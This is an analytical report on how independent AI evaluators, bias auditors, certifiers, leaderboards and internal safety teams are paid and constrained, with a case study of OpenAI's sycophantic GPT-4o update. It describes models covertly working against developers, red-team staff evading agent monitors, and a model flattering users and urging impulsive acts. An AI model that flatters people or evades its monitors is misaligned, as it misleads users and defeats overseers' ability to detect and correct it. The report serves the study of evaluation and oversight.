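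On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced an agreement that did not meet the letter's first condition. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which included attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in the six months to August.

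Accenture already had a large commercial relationship with Anthropic, the company it was going to examine. Anthropic (2025) had announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use its coding tool, in what Amodei called "our largest ever deployment". Accenture also set up a business group to help its clients adopt Claude. It therefore has two reasons to avoid a damaging finding, which might lose it the evaluation contract and would make Claude harder to sell.

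Accenture still has some incentive to be honest. It needs Claude to work safely for its own clients, who could blame it if something went wrong. As a large customer, it can also be blunter with Anthropic than a small contractor could. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly but thought the money should come from pooled or government sources, which did not yet exist. The partnership is less than three months old, so it has no record to show which of these incentives is strongest.

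### Negotiations over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators might take what they learned to a competitor. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second company at the same time.

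The first proposal would probably make staff less willing to speak openly. The second could reduce an already small supply of evaluators if companies applied it to whole organisations. They evidently did not apply it that way to METR, because METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangements with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, and that the company could require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

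A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of their work:

- Apollo Research assesses whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
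- METR looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire analyses models' inner workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce examines how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site for six weeks.

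The AI commentator Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of the assessors, for over $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work. An evaluator that writes mainly for the developer's engineers is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

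Other critics objected to the restrictions on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

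### Comparing the terms

The best documented agreements are Apollo's with OpenAI and METR's with Anthropic, which was for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| Term | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time people for 11 weeks | Six people for four months |
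| Material | Data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and a private risk report | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
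| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | Whether the company made any, and whether important findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures for METR's staffing and interviews. METR's work took about 28 person-weeks. Apollo's project at OpenAI will take around 100 if all six of its staff work full time. That would make OpenAI's programme larger by this measure, even though its rules on talking to employees are stricter.

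OpenAI also lets Apollo publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings but makes Apollo less useful to an employee who wants to raise an alarm. The FAA inspector Bobby Boutris had records to support his complaints about Southwest Airlines, whereas an employee with only a well-founded suspicion would depend on OpenAI to confirm it. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

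The right to disclose such limits is a significant protection because readers can at least discover that something important is missing and treat the report with more caution. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

METR took no payment from Anthropic except free tokens, and its policy also rules out money from OpenAI. By contrast, the company Accenture is examining pays it directly. Both evaluators could lose their access, but Accenture would also lose revenue.

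The four-month and six-week projects at OpenAI also end on their own. A company that is unhappy with an evaluator can decline to arrange another project, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary change of plan. Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority applies here too. A law or a long contract that a company could not easily break would reduce the risk.

### The companies' reasons for secrecy

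Frontier developers have reasons for confidentiality besides avoiding embarrassment. Their training methods are very valuable to competitors, and embedded evaluators can see many of them. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a company could reasonably worry about future attacks.

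In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason concerns safety as well as profit, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a method for speeding it up could increase the danger.

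The same argument also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration led to any particular redaction. A person with experience of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The overlap was especially large in METR's study, because evidence about how a company speeds up its research is valuable to competitors and evaluators for the same reason.

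Anthropic kept Amodei's promise in a narrow sense by letting METR state its main conclusions freely. But readers cannot check those conclusions without the evidence, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Letting a second evaluator read the redacted evidence in confidence would address this problem without revealing anything to competitors.

### Criticism that reached the public

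METR has published findings that its hosts are unlikely to have welcomed. In May 2026 it concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the company's report alone, but it agreed in the end because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

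Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR wrote a second review to reflect the expected changes. METR published both reviews and recommended the original to readers. If it had withdrawn its original criticism because of the corrections, Anthropic would have gotten the benefit of the review without the embarrassment.

In March a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal AI agents by trying to evade them, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and Redwood each sent an employee to do the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These tests resemble planting a known flaw to see whether an inspector finds it, and they provide more direct evidence than a review of the monitoring policy would.

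The November study led to METR's most consequential criticism. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

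METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A lenient evaluator would be tempted to omit this finding, because a company that may have failed to notice crossing its own threshold has reason to doubt the rest of its risk assessment.

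### What the evaluators left out

METR has been unusually frank about the concessions it made in its early 2026 project. It acknowledged that its reliance on good working relationships with the companies affected the project's design and individual decisions. It challenged redactions only when the matter seemed quite important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies.

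Leaving out weak, marginal claims is ordinary good editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator with no relationship to protect might have investigated some of those claims further, until it could defend or reject them. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, because a customer or legislator may want to know which company is the most careless. AISI's survey had the same drawback because it reported results for all developers together.

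METR had no motive to exaggerate these concessions, so they are good evidence that dependence on access produces some leniency, though they provide little evidence of how much. The published reviews do not settle how much either. In both of its reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR criticised the company and then agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low. That could be because the risk was low, or because an evaluator that depends on a company for access finds it easier to criticise the company's reasoning than its conclusion.

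Readers also see only the reviews that a company allows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. There is no sign that Anthropic has vetoed other reviews, but its power to do so makes the published record harder to interpret. If an evaluator wrote ten reviews, four of them adverse, and a company vetoed two of those four, the public would see two adverse reviews out of eight, or 25 per cent instead of 40.

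Companies could withdraw silently from METR's early 2026 project, which leaves a similar gap. Four companies took part to the end, but outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left when it saw what METR was finding.

The evidence therefore fits a mild form of the leniency prediction. METR's record does not fit the strong form, in which evaluators tell their hosts whatever the hosts want to hear. But METR takes no money from developers and is well funded by donors, so it is the evaluator least likely to show the effect. Its record is little reassurance about an evaluator that also depends on the developer for revenue.

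### Wider access within fixed boundaries

Evaluators have mostly widened their scope, the opposite of what was predicted. Two years ago a typical outside test covered a finished model, but METR, Apollo and Transluce now examine training, internal use, monitoring and the developers' own tests. This work is neither cheap nor standard. It expanded while donors were generous and after a serious incident had embarrassed a developer, so its growth does not show what would happen if money became scarce.

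The narrowness that critics see at OpenAI comes from the company's control over access, apparently not from cost. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Such limits could cause even a well-run assessment to miss a problem just outside its scope. But a team with four months and a precise question may learn more than one that can look at everything and has to choose where to start.

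Because each assessor has a different subject, OpenAI will also seldom get two opinions on the same question. The signatories of the September letter wanted several evaluators partly so that readers could see where the evaluators disagreed. But Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour during training. If their work overlaps enough, any disagreement between them would be a rare chance to check one AI evaluator's judgement against another's.

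The prediction that evaluators will examine paperwork instead of the product also has some support. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A review like this can catch a bad argument but not a false statement about what happened in a test. While they were writing the review, however, other METR staff were in Anthropic's offices interviewing employees and analysing the company's data.

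## AI audits, certificates and rankings sold to companies

Unlike METR, many firms sell their evaluations, including audits of hiring software, certificates for AI products and private tests linked to a public ranking of chatbots. Careful sellers should win business from careless ones if customers want accurate results, but they are at a disadvantage if customers want a low price or a favourable result.

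### Bias audits in New York

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers software that replaces or "substantially" assists an employer's judgement about whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day. The software's developer has no duties under the law, although it usually holds the data the auditor needs, as Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work*.

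The audit consists mainly of one calculation. The auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the software advances, then divides each group's share by the highest share. If the software advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the software. But rejected applicants could cite that figure in a lawsuit, so the employer has a strong reason to want a higher one.

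According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which practising auditors wrote, the auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the software, and must not have a financial interest in the companies that did. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts in the law's first months. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some employers had early audits done by another of their own departments, which considered itself independent. Two interviewees said that advising clients on AI earned them more than auditing. American law bars accountants from selling certain other services to companies whose accounts they audit, but auditors of hiring software disagreed about whether they could also advise the companies they audited. One argued that working closely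 with clients led to better audits because it improved the clients' records.

The same auditor said the city's guidance hardly dealt with how to choose data. An auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors who mentioned this said they would never do it. Some guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid, and one described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split.

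### Few published audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the first attempt to count the audits, found very few. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the study, as job seekers would. With some help from the employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

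The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. Two companies using identical software can reach opposite conclusions. Of 26 employers that replied to questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that uses no such software from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

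They also suspected that employers were holding back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they collected were below 0.8, but auditors had told Groves's team that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because the fines are at most $547,500 a year if the city charges for one violation a day, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

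These early results came from a sample drawn largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, covering 116 audits by 11 auditors up to November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. Wright's team had about 30 for each distinct report, and if 2.3 per cent of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of all reports that size will contain at least one low ratio. Employers therefore do publish some unwelcome figures, which counts against the strongest version of the leniency prediction, although nobody knows how many worse audits remain private.

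### Audits of random numbers

The published audits were often too weak to show whether a tool was biased. The rules let an auditor use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. If scores are random, about half of every group will be above the median, and the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the software is. These audits did not really test the product, but they were unusual, since only 16 per cent of audit reports used test data of any kind.

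Missing information was a much more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of white applicants, a ratio of 1. If another 60 applicants of unknown race were all Black and rejected, the true ratio would be 0.63. Under extreme assumptions like this one, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the others, 28 per cent could have been.

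Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example seems to merge all the data, which obscures differences between jobs and employers. If a tool advances 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women at one employer, and the reverse at another, with equal numbers of applicants, each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5 but the combined ratio is a perfect 1.

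An auditor could follow the rules in most of these respects and still produce an uninformative report. Some auditors did more than the law required. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* supplements the required calculation with a risk assessment and a review of how the company controls bias. Others have made the calculation cheaper. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) of the audit firm Eticas, describes software the firm built to automate it. Automation might free auditors to investigate odd results. But the law requires employers to buy only the calculation, and many clients first asked whether even that was worth the money.

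### The city's own checks

For the first two years, New York had no strict regulator that might have changed what employers wanted from an audit. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department responsible.

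The Comptroller's back-check suggests that the city missed most of the visible faults. Auditors' fees alone therefore can't explain the law's weak results, because an employer with a careless audit, or no audit, had little reason to expect a penalty.

The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, is more aggressive about enforcement in general. Both law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, since they sell advice on preparing for it.

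### Certificates for AI products

Software companies mostly buy certificates voluntarily, because large customers ask for them before signing a contract. Three kinds matter most for AI.

SOC 2 is a type of security report designed by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. An accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data and gives an opinion on those protections. A "type 1" report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over several months. The company describes its own system and chooses many of the controls, such as rules for who can open a database and how quickly a departing employee loses access. A good SOC 2 report is useful evidence that a system is secure, but a chatbot running on that system could still give dangerous advice.

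ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and recording what it does about them. The auditor certifies this management system. That fits the prediction that evaluating bodies will come to examine procedures instead of products, but the standard was designed this way from the start, so cost pressure on auditors need not be the reason.

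AIUC-1 goes against the prediction. It is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. Certification involves technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter. If a software update introduces a flaw at a random moment, the next quarterly test will come about six weeks later on average, compared with six months for an annual test. In 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. AIUC-1 shows that buyers can get direct testing in a commercial market, though the offering is too new to have a record of what the tests catch or miss.

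### Auditors on their competitors

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits. She objects that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, a developer hires a firm that helped design the safety controls under review. The firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, and customers mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system.

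Another professional auditor made a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

Both would gain from rules that kept cheaper rivals out, and neither complaint is evidence of how common bad audits are. But the economic logic is sound. Suppose a thorough audit costs $60,000 to carry out and a superficial one $15,000, and both end in the same certificate. A buyer who only needs the certificate will choose the superficial audit, and the thorough firm must cut its work or lose the sale. Price competition then lowers audit quality even if no client asks for a lenient verdict. Police forces in England also bought forensic tests on price, but they set quality requirements.

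Cost matters for good reasons too. Desai warns that if assurance becomes too expensive, smaller developers will go without it.

### Britain's plan to grow the market

The British government wants more firms to sell AI assurance, its term for audits, certificates, testing and related services. It hopes that trustworthy assurance will encourage businesses to adopt AI, and that Britain can export the service. In November 2024 it counted 524 firms in the market, which employed more than 12,000 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy. It thought this contribution could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. A year later it had announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and plans for a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills assessors need.

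The numbers of firms and jobs and the value of sales are reasonable measures of an industrial policy, but they don't measure the quality of the audits. If competition halved the time auditors spent on each system and sales tripled as a result, all three figures would improve. The code of ethics and the work on skills are a sensible response, but they only regulate auditors' training and conduct, so to learn how many flaws auditors miss, the government would have to pay for repeat audits of a sample of systems. Fifty repeat audits at £40,000 each would cost £2 million, which is little compared with the size of the market.

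### A leaderboard of chatbots

LMArena runs a website where anyone can ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. A statistical method turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of contests between them. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and developers soon used its rankings in their advertising.

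LMArena lets people vote for free and earns money from some of the companies it ranks. It became a company in 2025, raised money from investors, and that September began selling evaluations to developers who want to know how the public judges their models. The company says these sales had reached an annual rate of $30 million by the end of the year.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the best-known criticism of LMArena. It found that a handful of developers could privately test many versions of a model before release and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, and training on such data can improve results on a related test by up to 112 per cent in relative terms. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard. The study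 appeared in April 2025, before LMArena sold evaluations, so fees from developers cannot explain what it found.

Testing many variants and publishing only the highest score raises that score even if no variant is better than the rest. Every rating includes some luck, because it depends on which users voted and what they asked. If a developer does this with 27 equally good variants, the published score will on average be two standard deviations of noise above the true level. With 1,000 votes per variant against opponents of similar strength, one standard deviation is roughly 11 points.

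| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In rating points, with 1,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 7 |

A lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of contests instead of 50. Voters would hardly notice the difference, but it could move a model up several places when the leading ratings are close together. In practice the variants differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score also finds a better model. If the differences in quality are as large as the noise, the winner will score 2.8 standard deviations above the average variant, and half of that lead will reflect better quality.

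LMArena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models more than a year earlier, and that any developer could submit models for testing. It argued that when one developer chooses to run more tests than another, the second is not treated unfairly. It also disputed some of the study's figures, including the share of contests that involved open models. The reply is reasonable about equal treatment, but the ranking would still overrate whoever tested most, even if every developer had the same right to test. LMArena could remove this bias by discarding the votes from private testing and rating each released model on new ones.

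When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena published the votes, tightened its rules and said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected. It acted as a good evaluator should by running its own check and releasing a result that embarrassed a major developer. The episode also shows a limit of ranking models by public preference, since Meta could win votes by making a model more pleasant to talk to, whether or not it was better at anything else.

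### When buyers want a true answer

The three products differ in who pays and in what that customer can do about a bad result.

| | Bias audit | Certificate | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The employer, or the company that built the tool | The company that sells the AI product | Developers, for private evaluations |
| What the payer mainly wants | A cheap report that satisfies the law and is safe to publish | A recognised certificate at a low price | Accurate feedback in private and a high rank in public |
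| What the payer can do after a bad result | Leave it unpublished and risk a fine | Fix the fault and try again, or try another auditor | Release a different version |
| Who else needs the truth | Job applicants | Customers and insurers | People choosing a model |

The same customer can want different things at different times, most clearly in the case of the leaderboard. A developer choosing among 27 variants wants the private scores to be as accurate as possible so that it doesn't pick the wrong one. Once it has chosen, it wants a high published score. Employers in New York have a similar reason to want the truth in private. DLA Piper advises them to consider having lawyers re-examine their existing audits under legal privilege, which helps to keep the findings out of court. Some employers who paid for an audit and never posted it may have learned a good deal from it. In these cases the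 buyers do want rigour, but the public benefits only if they act on what they learn.

An insurer wants accuracy for longer, because it pays if the evaluation is wrong. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI agents and pays $1 million for each one that causes a serious loss. If an audit puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent, the insurer has to charge at least $10,000 per agent to cover its expected payouts. If it charges that amount and the true risk is 2 per cent, it will collect $10 million and should expect to pay out $20 million. It would therefore gain by paying up to $10,000 per agent for an audit that revealed the true risk.

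Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance makes it less attractive to understate the risks of AI. Insurers that cover cyber-attacks already offer lower premiums to companies with good security and turn away some with poor security. Owners of commercial buildings have put on new roofs to get better terms. These precedents are encouraging, but insurers learned to price both kinds of risk from past claims, and AI agents have a short history of claims. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also point out that many products rely on the same few underlying models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

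An insurer also has no financial reason to investigate damage beyond its policy limit. If an agent could cause $1 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer does not bear the other $990 million. AIUC has a stake in both certificates and insurance. Strict tests should reduce claims, while easy ones would sell more certificates, so its incentives depend on how much of the insured risk it keeps rather than passes to other companies. After a few years, insurers could compare the claims from certified agents with those from similar uncertified agents. If the certified agents cause just as many losses, the tests are missing whatever causes them.

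## Safety teams inside AI companies

A safety team inside a frontier developer has only one client, its employer, whereas an audit firm that loses a client can look for another. The team tests models before release, builds safeguards against misuse and advises senior managers on whether a model is safe to launch. Those managers decide whether to follow the advice, set the team's budget and deadlines, and choose how much of its work to publish.

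An internal safety team can use training data and monitoring records every day, while outside evaluators have to negotiate for them. It can also get a fault corrected while a model is still in training. But it normally has only as much authority as its employer gives it. Boeing's authorized representatives also judged their own employer's product, though they did so on behalf of the FAA.

The biggest cost of a safety team's work is usually a delayed release. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company $500 million and let the team find and fix any serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. The company would save money by waiting only if the chance of a flaw was above 25 per cent. If it counted everyone's losses, it would wait whenever the chance was above 2.5 per cent. When the chance is between those two figures, a team that argues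 for delay is serving the public but asking its employer to lose money.

### An update that users liked

In spring 2025 GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened, in unusual detail for a company's account of its own mistake.

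The problem arose during reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each response and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

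OpenAI did not give the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. It still does at 30 per cent, by 0.71 to 0.69, but at 40 per cent the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Starting from 20 per cent, two changes that each add ten points to the weight of user feedback would look fine when tested separately but cause flattery when combined.

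The finished update then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Standard sets of questions on maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and high-stakes subjects such as suicide | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff using the model and judging how it behaved | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
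| A/B test | A small group of users, measured by their ratings, preferences and use of the model | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI therefore had two favourable sets of figures and unquantified doubts from its expert testers. The testers had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI describes the decision as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This framing required the testers' impressions to outweigh the figures, without requiring anyone to show that the figures measured the right thing. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

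The A/B test was particularly bad at catching this fault. OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to test it, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both. Users also had little reason to complain, like the clients in Prendergast's model who receive a benefit by mistake. A user whom ChatGPT encourages to make a rash decision may press thumbs-up straight away and regret the decision months later.

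Commenting on OpenAI's account the day it appeared, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B tests more weight than the experts' judgment. That seems right for this update, but it doesn't mean a tester's unease should always stop a launch. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since the previous May, and it has not disclosed how often testers felt uneasy about an update that caused no trouble. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days of the full release.

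The company promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It also added tests for sycophancy, which would let testers who were uneasy about a model support their concerns with a measurement.

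### Days instead of months

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was drastically shortening its safety tests. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and found that testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that testing time had fallen from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that a current tester called this reckless. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* noted that the short deadlines also applied to outside groups.

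OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Automation could justify much of the reduction in testing time. Suppose that each day of testing has a one in forty chance of exposing a particular flaw. Testers would miss the flaw 4 per cent of the time if they had six months, or about 125 working days, and 88 per cent of the time if they had five days. If automation let them do ten times as much work in a day, they would miss it 28 per cent of the time in five days. But automation mostly speeds up tests that already exist. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, which suggests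 that people need time to work out what to look for.

The following week OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling the most serious risks. It planned to use more automated evaluations, because it was updating its models more often, and to keep expert-led "deep dives". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but a safety team working under them knows that a less careful competitor can lead the company to weaken its standards.

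Rushed testing does not obviously explain the GPT-4o failure. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its testers ran out of time. The company had no launch-stage test for sycophancy, and running the existing tests for another month would not have added one.

### Meta's instant decisions

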